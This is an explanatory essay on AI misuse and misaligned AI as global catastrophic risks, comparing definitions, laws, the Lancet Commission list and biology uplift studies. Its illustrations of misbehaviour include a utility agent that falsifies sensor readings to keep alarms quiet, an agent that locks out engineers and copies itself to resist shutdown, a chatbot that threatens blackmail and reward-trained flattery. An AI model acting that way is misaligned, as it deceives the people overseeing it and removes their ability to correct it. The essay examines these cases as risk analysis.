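# AI Misuse and Misaligned AI as Global Catastrophic Risks, and the Lessons of Slow-Onset Catastrophes

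## The terms: global catastrophe, misuse and misalignment

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event or process that seriously damages human well-being worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war and severe pandemics, and extreme climate change is often included. Artificial intelligence is a newer candidate, but the worry is old. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 about machines that might come to dominate people, and the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener took up the idea in 1950 and 1960 respectively, as Kasirzadeh recounts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

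Today the two main worries about AI are misuse and misalignment. Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals, or takes actions, that its developers and users did not intend. Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a survey volume that did much to establish the vocabulary, already had a chapter on AI. The editors put it under unintended consequences, with climate change and pandemics, and covered hostile acts in a separate part of the book, though they conceded that such groupings are often fairly arbitrary. AI now belongs in both parts because it could cause harm either way.

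### What "risk" means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. It defines risk as the combination of probability and severity. Storing chlorine gas next to a school, for example, is a hazard. The probability is how likely the tank is to leak, and the severity is how badly a leak would hurt people.

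That is tidy, and hardly anybody sticks to it. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, finds at least four senses of the word in use:

- An unwanted event that may occur. Someone who calls power-seeking AI "a major risk to humanity" is using the word this way.
- The cause of such an event, as when an engineer says that insufficient testing is a risk.
- The probability of the event. The risk that a language model answers a given question wrongly might be about 5%.
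- The expected loss, meaning the probability multiplied by the cost. If a medical chatbot gives bad advice in 1% of consultations, and the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk is $5,000 per consultation.

Confusing these meanings of "risk" does little harm when discussing everyday dangers, but it matters much more with catastrophes. A one-in-10,000 chance of ten million deaths has the same expected loss as the certainty of 1,000 deaths, but few governments would treat the two alike. A speaker who says that AI-assisted terrorism "is a risk" may mean only that it could happen, while the audience hears that it probably will.

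In the term "global catastrophic risk", "risk" means an unwanted event. Baum (2009), reviewing Bostrom and Cirkovic's book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, described the class as the risks of highest magnitude, whatever their probability. Putting AI misuse in that class is therefore a claim about how bad its worst outcomes could be, and how likely they are needs separate evidence.

Probability here means the confidence a reasonable observer should have, on the present evidence, that a catastrophe will happen. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by counting craters, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, or for most of the dangers that worry people in this field. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives the example of a cave that may or may not have a hungry lion in it. If you cannot tell, the cave is unsafe for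 you, even if it is in fact empty. New evidence can change the probability even though nothing in the cave has changed.

### Global and existential catastrophes

Bostrom and Cirkovic admit that their term lacks a sharp definition. They fix it with two examples instead. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage is not a global catastrophe. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion is one, even if some region of the world escapes it. Between those examples lies a factor of a thousand, and Bostrom and Cirkovic leave everything in the gap vague on purpose, because they see no need for a precise cut-off at that stage. (Lawmakers, who do need one, have since written their own numbers.)

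A global catastrophe therefore need not end the world. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples include the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza and both world wars. Events of this size are fairly common in history, though rare within a single lifetime. Bostrom points out that the catastrophes of the twentieth century barely show on a graph of world population.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) classifies each risk by its scope, which runs from one person to all future generations, and its intensity, which runs from barely noticeable to terminal. A global catastrophic risk has at least global scope and at least "endurable" intensity, meaning significant harm that does not wholly ruin people's lives. The book counts probability as part of a risk's severity, whereas Bostrom's later paper uses "severity" only for how badly the disaster would affect people, so that severity and likelihood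 can be discussed separately.

Existential risk is a narrower term. Bostrom defines it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for a desirable future. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* examines the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." Both definitions include more than extinction. Bostrom also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a future that is technologically advanced but irremediably bad.

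Every existential catastrophe is also a global catastrophe, but most global catastrophes are not existential. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Both wars would far exceed the threshold for a global catastrophe, and the war that kills everyone would also be existential. The war that kills 99% would leave about 80 million survivors at today's population, and Bostrom thinks one might expect people to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse of that kind. That war would be existential only if they never rebuilt.

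Parfit also concluded that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only the last 1% of deaths takes away the whole future. Readers can reject this claim about value and still use the classification.

Researchers still disagree about exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* considers, among other questions, whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value. Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, while Kasirzadeh argues that smaller AI harms could also accumulate into one. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so humans could slowly change into another species and flourish without this being a catastrophe.

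### Models, agents and intentions

An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on data, that takes an input and produces an output. An AI system is a model combined with other software, such as a chat window or a content filter. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming and translating, unlike a program that can only play chess. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and it can lose that status quickly as more capable models appear.

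A plain chatbot answers one question at a time, while an AI agent receives a goal and works towards it over many steps, with little or no human supervision. The agent may create files, act on websites, or hand parts of the job to other agents. This matters for safety because a person usually has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before it does harm, but an agent's bad step can take effect at once.

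AI misuse is the easiest of the harms to define. It occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, adds that the use must go against the developer's intent. That condition makes sense for a company policing its customers, but it is too narrow for a survey of global dangers because it would exclude a government that trained its own model to attack another country's power grid. The broader definition, without this condition, is better here.

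Misaligned AI is harder to define, because "actions its developers did not intend" could describe any error. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes by asking whether the system knowingly caused the harm. By "knowingly" they mean that the reason for the harmful output was present in the system or its training, where a researcher could in principle find it. The system need not be conscious or able to put the reason into words. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral, it has made a mistake, because the harm came from a fact outside the system. A chatbot that praises every argument its user claims to like, because human raters rewarded agreement during training, is mildly misaligned. The term covers everything from such flattery to an elaborate plan to escape oversight.

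An AI system can fail because it lacks skill or because it has the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could navigate well but had learned the wrong goal. Making a system more capable tends to reduce mistakes caused by lack of skill, but it also makes a system with the wrong goal better at pursuing it.

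Alignment also depends on whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and these can conflict. An AI that does what its user wants is aligned with that user but not necessarily safe, since the user may be a terrorist. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future AI agents with general intelligence would bring a risk of catastrophe whether they were misaligned or aligned, in the aligned case through human misuse. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, though they do not think this trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse is inevitable in principle.

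Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase only for severe cases, in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and distinguish it from the misbehaviour of present-day systems. They cite an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them. That chatbot was misaligned, because nobody intended such messages, but a developer who can still alter a chatbot or switch it off has not lost control of it. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely but is not the only possible cause, since a person could also instruct a system to escape. Loss of control can also happen passively, when people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they give up control without any system resisting them.

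The remaining harms involve neither a malicious user nor a misaligned AI. Mistakes come from missing information or lack of ability. Structural risks, as Shah and colleagues call them, come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any single one of them would not have prevented the harm.

### One failure at a water utility

Suppose a city's water utility puts an AI agent in charge of its pumps and chlorine dosing. One night, contaminated water reaches 200,000 homes and several thousand people fall ill. The harm is the same in each version that follows.

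In the first case, a gang that wants to extort money from the city uses a frontier model to find a flaw in the utility's network and to write the code that stops the chlorine. This is misuse, because the gang wanted the harm and the model did what its user asked. The developer might have prevented it by blocking or detecting such requests, and the utility might have done so by repairing the flaw.

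In a second version of the case, there is no gang. During training, the developer scored the agent on how rarely the water-quality alarms went off, as a proxy for clean water, so the agent learned to keep the alarms quiet. On the night in question, it does this by sending false readings to the alarm system while the chlorine level drops. Nobody wanted this, and the agent had the true readings all along. The agent is misaligned because the cause is what it learned. The repair has to begin with its training and a way to check its reports against the water itself.

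Or the agent may have learned the right goal but make a mistake. Suppose a technician fits a new sensor that reports in different units, and nobody tells the agent. It reads a normal chlorine level as a dangerous overdose and cuts the supply. Ordinary safety engineering would probably have caught the error, for example through a separate device that rejects any dose below the legal minimum, or a trial at one small plant before the whole city.

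The structural version takes longer. Over several summers, the region's utilities, farms and factories all let agents run their pumps when electricity is cheapest. Each agent does what its owner wants. As more agents join, the pumping bunches into the same hour, the power supply falters, pressure in the water mains drops, and dirty groundwater seeps in through old joints. Retraining the city's agent would not have helped, because the others would have caused the drop without it, so someone has to set rules for the whole region.

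In all these versions, the engineers can take the agent offline by morning and run the plant by hand. They would lose control if the agent had changed the passwords and had copies of itself on outside computers that restored its access each time the engineers cut it off. The misaligned agent could cause this, and so could the gang, by instructing an agent to make itself impossible to remove.

Several thousand people getting sick in one city would fall far short of a global catastrophe. If the same thing happened in every large city, the harm would be far more severe, but each version would keep its label, because the label depends on who, if anyone, intended the harm and on where the error lay.

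Shah and colleagues warn that their categories overlap, so an actual incident may fit more than one. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle its own model out of the company. At the utility, the gang might discover that the agent already falsifies its readings and time the attack to exploit this. The engineers would then have to secure the network and also retrain the agent.

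## Which tests of a global catastrophic risk AI meets

Federal and California law both define catastrophe, but at very different scales. The federal Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as quoted in *Global existential risks*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. It defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This is narrower than Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, which also include a collapse without recovery.

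Congress set no minimum death toll or probability for a global catastrophic risk. It also defined a wider class of "threats", which covers anything that may, "with varying likelihood", lead to the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. Under such loose wording, AI qualifies if it could possibly cause a civilisation-wide disaster. Its inclusion doesn't depend on that argument, because Congress named the use and development of AI among the areas for the government to assess.

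The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency were responsible for coordinating that assessment. Their agencies turned to a research centre that the policy institute RAND runs for Homeland Security. RAND (2024) examined six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The researchers concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the next decade, though they did not expect the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes to grow.

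RAND's assessment supports calling AI a global catastrophic risk, but a good part of that support comes from AI's possible effects on the other five hazards on that list. RAND first discusses how AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage more likely or worse, all of which overlap with those hazards. It then discusses harms that belong more to AI itself, such as the disruption of governments, economies and infrastructure, and "global human disempowerment", in which people lose the power to decide their own future.

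### California's much lower bar

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to companies that train frontier models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

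- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislators also excluded risks that come from information publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model, from lawful federal government activity, or from a model working with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

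California's threshold of 50 casualties is far below the scale of a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic give an earthquake that kills 10,000 people, 200 times that threshold, as an example of a disaster too small to count. They do count a pandemic that kills 10 million, which is 200,000 times the threshold. The financial gap is smaller, but their figure of $10 trillion is still 10,000 times California's $1 billion.

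The low threshold suits California's purpose. Under SB 53, the largest developers have to publish how they assess and limit such risks, and developers have to report serious incidents to the state. If the threshold were 10 million deaths, a company would have very little to report until it was much too late. But a single bomb or factory fire could do enough harm to meet the law's definition, so a developer that declares a "catastrophic risk" is not necessarily describing a threat to the whole world.

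The law is also narrower than its low threshold suggests, because it covers only three kinds of incident. In the earlier example, a gang poisoned a water supply and several thousand people fell ill, which could easily be enough casualties to meet the threshold. But the gang directed the attack, and the model only found the flaw and wrote the code, so it is doubtful that the model acted without human oversight. Chlorine dosing is also not obviously a chemical weapon. A court might well find that the attack fell outside the definition, although it is a clear case of AI misuse.

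### A billion years of healthy life

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health set a far stricter test. In 2022, the medical journal *The Lancet* announced the panel of 35 specialists in health, economics, security, governance and technology, which presented its report in Berlin in October 2026. The panel reviewed hundreds of possible threats and kept 17. According to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026), a threat qualified if it would cause the loss of more than one billion years of healthy life before 2100 in the panel's reference scenario or, in the case of AI and nuclear war, if it could cause human extinction.

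The unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost through early death, illness or disability. A woman who dies at 40 when she could have lived in good health to 80 accounts for 40 DALYs. COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs, so the threshold equals two COVID-19 pandemics. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) takes this comparison from the Commission's report.

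COVID-19 would therefore reach only half of the Commission's threshold. But the World Health Organization estimates that it caused more than 10 million excess deaths, so it passes the test that Bostrom and Cirkovic illustrated with their influenza pandemic. The Commission's test adds up all the losses from one kind of threat over 75 years, whereas Bostrom and Cirkovic had single events in mind.

A threat must also have a remedy. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the programme page for the Berlin event, describes threats as the largest causes of future health loss that are "amenable to policy action". The Commission's co-chair Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, called this definition "deliberately inclusive", according to Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, and that is why obesity is on the same list as nuclear war. The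 whole list runs as follows:

- With extinction potential: the malicious use of AI, and nuclear conflict with the famine that would follow it.
- Other major catastrophic threats: obesity, smoking, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing; naturally occurring pandemics, drug-resistant microbes and malnutrition among children; air pollution and climate change; conventional war, unequal incomes, poor education and the collapse of international health aid.

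The Commission left out ischaemic heart disease and several cancers because governments already spend heavily on them, Infobae reports. Asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory end humanity, but the Commission judged them too unlikely this century. It also omitted "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, because nobody has built any yet and, as Dockrill explains, it is too early to put numbers on the danger. A place on the list therefore depends on a risk's size, likelihood, neglect and the chance of doing something about it. By including AI, the Commission judged an AI catastrophe likely enough to list, unlike a supervolcanic eruption.

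Press accounts differ on whether the billion-DALY threshold counts all the harm a threat is forecast to cause or only the avoidable part. Kanem describes the 15 other threats as each forecast to cause a billion DALYs in the reference scenario, while Dockrill describes a billion that the world could avoid. A threat forecast to cause two billion DALYs, of which governments could prevent only a small fraction, would meet Kanem's version of the test but not Dockrill's. The difference hardly matters for AI, which qualifies because of its potential to cause extinction.

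The Commission still estimated the burden from AI, at about 10.4 billion DALYs by 2100 according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. That is about ten times the threshold. It is less than half the estimate for obesity (23.1 billion) but more than five times the 1.89 billion DALYs that the Commission thinks the world would avert by holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C.

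The Commission's estimates for AI and climate change are not comparable enough to show that AI is five times as dangerous. The climate figure includes extreme heat and air pollution, but the Commission concedes that it could not fully count droughts, water shortages, lost harvests and displaced people. For AI, CNN quotes the Commission's report as saying there has been "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude", so the panel relied on forecasters, who disagreed widely. An earlier note on the project, CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, had called malicious AI a "wildcard".

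By a rough calculation that is not the Commission's own method, AI meets this test of one billion DALYs in expected loss, but the margin depends heavily on whose forecast is used. If eight billion people died and each lost 40 years of healthy life, the total would be 320 billion DALYs, so a probability of about 0.3% is enough to reach the threshold. The Commission reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, put the chance of AI-driven extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, which gives an expected loss of about 1.3 billion DALYs. AI specialists put it at 3%, which gives 9.6 billion. Catastrophes that stop short of extinction would add something to both figures.

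The Commission's "malicious use" category also covers misaligned AI, although the label suggests only misuse and headlines mostly presented it that way. According to Infobae, the Commission's pathways include cascading failures in hospitals and other essential services that rely on AI, as well as loss of control over autonomous agents whose goals drift from the ones their designers gave them. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* describes "agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence" that creates subgoals leading it to seek "human disempowerment or elimination". This is misalignment, which can happen without any malicious person. The Commission's finding is therefore evidence about AI misuse and misaligned AI together, and it would be a mistake to cite the 10.4 billion, or the extinction potential, for misuse alone.

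### Two lists that frame AI differently

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that publishes a regular survey of global catastrophic risks, covers AI in its 2026 report only as it bears on military decisions. That excludes AI-designed pathogens and models that escape their developers. The omission doesn't necessarily mean the foundation thinks those dangers are small. It has to choose topics for a report with only a handful of chapters, and military AI is the part of the subject closest to existing weapons. But anyone using the report as a checklist would get a very incomplete picture of the dangers from AI.

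For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts how severe they expected each of 33 risks to be. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest climb of any risk between the two lists. The Forum counts an event as a global risk if it would harm a significant proportion of the world's economy, population or natural resources, a threshold that is vague but clearly well above California's.

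These ranks are weaker evidence about catastrophe than they seem. A rank is relative, so AI could be 30th because respondents thought it harmless in the short run, or because they were more worried about wars and trade disputes. Respondents could also have taken "adverse outcomes" to mean lost jobs. The Forum lists misinformation and cyber insecurity separately, so some of the harm AI might do counts towards those entries instead. The survey does show that many respondents expect harm from AI to grow over the decade compared with the other dangers on the list.

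### Four hard cases

The table shows how SB 53, the 2022 Act, the Lancet Commission's measure and Bostrom's definition of existential risk differ when applied to the same events.

| Event | SB 53 | 2022 Act (global catastrophic risk) | Lancet Commission | Existential, in Bostrom's sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack with AI help kills 60 people | Yes, if the model's part fits one of the three kinds | No | No | No |
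| An engineered pandemic, planned with AI help, kills tens of millions | Yes | Yes | Yes, under AI | Only if humanity never recovers |
| AI advice in a crisis leads to nuclear war | Probably not | Yes | Yes, under nuclear conflict | Only if humanity never recovers |
| An AI-enabled world dictatorship lasts indefinitely, with few deaths | No | Arguably | Hardly registers | Yes, if it is permanent and bad enough |

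Suppose a frontier model gives a small group expert help with a nerve agent, and the group kills 60 people in a railway station. This would fit California's definition almost perfectly. On the Lancet scale, if each victim lost 50 healthy years, the attack would account for 3,000 DALYs. It would take more than 300,000 such attacks to reach a billion, or about a dozen every day until 2100. The attack would not be a global catastrophe, but it would be evidence about a global catastrophic risk, because it would show that a model can give real help with a chemical weapon.

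The engineered pandemic meets nearly every test, but "with AI help" could describe very different amounts of help. A model might have enabled a novice to release a pathogen, or it might have saved a trained virologist a few days of research. The death toll would be the same, but AI would deserve most of the blame in the first case and almost none in the second. SB 53 handles this by requiring that the model "materially contribute" and by making an exception for publicly available information. The broader lists have no equivalent rule, at least in their headline categories. The Commission's list has entries for "naturally occurring" pandemics and for malicious AI, but none of its 17 titles covers a pathogen that people engineer without AI.

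In the nuclear case, an AI system summarising radar and satellite data for a president wrongly rates a false alarm as a probable attack, and the president orders a launch. Infobae reports that the Commission sees international crises as the greatest source of nuclear danger, ahead of accidents or isolated attacks, and a misreading like this one would happen during such a crisis. The system might simply have made a mistake, so there may be neither misuse nor misalignment. The resulting famine could reach every region of the world, so the event passes any test of scale. But most observers would call it a nuclear war, and AI's part could easily be left out of accounts of it. California's law would probably exclude it too if the president was American, because it exempts lawful federal activity. The Global Challenges Foundation's heading, which seemed narrow earlier, fits this case best.

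The dictatorship is the most awkward case for a measure based on DALYs. Suppose a government uses AI to watch and police its population so thoroughly that no opposition can form, then extends its rule to the whole world without much bloodshed. If people still live long lives in reasonable health, almost no DALYs are lost, because a year without political freedom does not count as a year of illness. The Commission's description of loss of control mentions disempowerment, but DALYs do not capture it unless people also get sick or die.

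Whether the 2022 Act covers such a regime depends on what it means to "set back" civilisation. People who count self-government as part of civilisation would say that a rich, healthy but unfree world had been set back, while those who look only at living standards might disagree. The regime would not be an existential risk under the Act, because humanity would not go extinct. It could be one under Bostrom's definition if it permanently and drastically destroyed humanity's potential. But nobody living in its first century could be sure it would last, and many governments that looked immovable have fallen.

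AI easily meets the broad tests because its worst possible outcomes are large enough. It is harder to judge whether AI meets the numerical test, and which outcomes count depends on whether we measure deaths, healthy years, or control over the future.

### Independent source or risk multiplier

An independent source of risk could cause a global catastrophe by itself, while a risk multiplier makes some other danger more likely or worse. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential governing the drivers of global and existential catastrophes* (2023) comes close to treating AI as a multiplier. The Council identified 10 hazards that could escalate globally from a catalogue of 302 that it had compiled with the UN's disaster-reduction office. It placed AI outside those 10, in a separate group with climate change, as one of the processes most able to "create, modify or amplify"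 other hazards.

There is a good practical case for the multiplier view. In the engineered pandemic, the pathogen is what kills people, so vaccines and checks on who can order dangerous DNA would protect them whether the attacker's adviser was a language model or a professor. The multiplier view also helps avoid blaming AI for dangers that already existed. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens long predate chatbots, so the fair measure of AI's contribution is how much it changes the risk.

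However, some outcomes do not require another hazard. The dictatorship in the last example requires no pathogen or nuclear weapon, and neither does a gradual, irreversible handover of decisions to AI systems. A misaligned AI with dangerous goals also differs from a tool that helps with one weapon, because it might choose among several means. If defenders blocked its access to a biology laboratory, it could attack the power grid instead. AI can also raise several risks at once. A single model that is easy to abuse might help with both pathogens and cyberattacks in the same month, and a list that mentions AI only under other entries does not show that these risks rise together.

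AI misuse is mostly a risk multiplier, since the attacker usually needs a weapon or a vulnerable network for the AI to work on. Misaligned AI is more plausibly an independent source of risk, though in many of the imagined catastrophes ordinary weapons do the harm. Multipliers can still belong on the lists. Climate change kills people directly through heat, but it is also a multiplier because it aggravates malnutrition and disease, and it is on the Lancet list.

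The choice does matter when the burdens of different threats are added together. The Commission's report lists nuclear weapons under both of its extinction threats. Common Dreams names autonomous nuclear weapons among the malicious uses of AI, and quotes the Commission's list of ways a nuclear war might start, which includes "AI deployment of nuclear weapons". The same war could therefore fall under both threats. The Commission calculated the burden of each threat separately, so, as Dockrill points out, adding the totals would count some losses more than once.

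A small example with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Say the chance of a nuclear war this century is 5% and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3%, and that each figure includes the same 1% chance that an AI system sets off a nuclear war. Adding the two gives 8%. The chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens is only 7%, if there is no other overlap, because the rule for combining them is

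P(AI or nuclear) = P(AI) + P(nuclear) − P(both).

Making AI perfectly safe would remove 3 percentage points of risk, and abolishing nuclear weapons would remove 5. Together these exceed the total risk of 7 points because either reform would prevent a nuclear war set off by an AI system. Each figure is correct on its own, so a government can use it to decide what to spend on that reform, but adding the two would overstate the benefit of doing both.

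The 5 points for abolition also depend on the AI system causing no catastrophe in a world without nuclear weapons. If the system pursued its goal by another route and caused a different catastrophe, abolition would remove only 4 points, and the remaining 3 would all come from AI.

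## How AI misuse could cause a global catastrophe

The case that AI misuse could cause a global catastrophe rests on four premises:

1. Some means of attack could do serious damage worldwide.
2. AI puts those means within reach of more people, or makes them more effective.
3. Some of those people would use them.
4. Safeguards and defences do not make up the difference.

If all four premises are true, AI raises the chance of a catastrophe, even if it only makes existing weapons easier to obtain and doesn't invent new ones. But "more people" and "some" are matters of degree, so a person can accept every premise and still think the added danger is small.

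### How much a tenfold rise matters

The size of the danger depends on the product of three quantities: the number of people able to mount a catastrophic attack, the share of them who try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt succeeds. The numbers in this table are invented, and every row assumes that one in a million of the people able to mount an attack tries each year.

| Case | People able | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successful attacks per year |
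|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30,000 | 10% | 0.003 |
| AI makes ten times as many people able, all equally skilled | 300,000 | 10% | 0.03 |
| The same, with defences that stop nine attacks in ten | 300,000 | 1% | 0.003 |
| AI adds 270,000 people who are much less skilled | 300,000 | 10% for the original 30,000, 1% for the rest | 0.0057 |

In the first row, a successful attack happens on average about once every 330 years. In the second row, ten times as many people have the same skill, so the average falls to about once every 33 years, and the chance of at least one success over three decades rises from about 9% to 59%. The second row assumes the same weapon and no increase in people's willingness to kill. To cancel the rise, defences would have to stop nine out of every ten attacks that would otherwise succeed.

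A tenfold rise matters much less if the newcomers are unlikely to succeed. In the last row, the danger nearly doubles, and defences that stopped about half of all attacks would cancel the increase. If AI gave beginners no help but doubled the experts' chance of success, from 10% to 20%, it would add slightly more danger than those 270,000 beginners do. Most experiments so far have tested beginners, so they don't measure how much AI helps experts.

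### Which attacks could reach global scale

Disease is the clearest example of how AI misuse could cause a global catastrophe, because infected people spread it without further effort from the attacker. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and the epidemic required no planning. Nerve gas and radioactive material mostly harm people near the place of release, so an attacker would need a huge number of releases to do comparable damage.

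The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, considers cyberattacks and biological weapons the most dangerous AI-enhanced weapons in the near term. It expects autonomous drones and automated military command to come later. A cyberattack on a global scale would have to shut down power, water or hospitals in many countries and keep them down. Known attacks have been far smaller, including those blamed on states. According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), saboteurs recently hit the refrigerators of some 700 French supermarkets, and France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

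In 2025, researchers at RAND asked whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could succeed by using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would want to.

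- **Nuclear weapons.** The team did not think AI could cause extinction this way. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.
- **Pathogens.** This was plausible but very hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
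- **Climate.** Ordinary warming would not cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but the AI would have to arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of them without international monitors stopping it.

The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to get people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer nevertheless thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

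When a person directs the AI, that person supplies the objective on RAND's list and may also supply the helpers and the secrecy. The physical obstacles remain, and very few attackers want to die along with everyone else. The Existential Risk Observatory argues against the RAND study that an AI already in control of humanity could force some people to kill others, and could take as long as it liked. That is a fair criticism of a study of extinction, but it is less relevant to misuse because it assumes the AI has already taken over.

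RAND's doubts about extinction also give little reassurance about catastrophes that kill tens of millions, because an attacker could cause one without reaching isolated islands.

### Whether AI helps beginners in biology

Researchers have tested the second premise most directly in biology. "Uplift" is the ability a person gains from AI beyond what an internet search would give, and early trials found little of it. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

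In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on a test of practical troubleshooting in virus laboratories, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. By 2026 the newest models were scoring 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

A model's exam scores don't show what a person can do with its help. Two studies published in February 2026 tried to measure this and reached different conclusions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked at a computer on eight sets of hard problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the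 internet. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, which suggests that the novices were not getting the best out of them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

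So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% managed to grow cells, against 55% in the other group, and people with AI got further through almost all the intermediate steps. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

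The trial tested models that are now more than a year old. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague (2026), researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reread the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models gave better advice. Because bad advice, and not only poor lab skills, held the participants back, better advice should make a difference. Nobody has yet repeated the full trial with current models, so the size of that difference is unknown.

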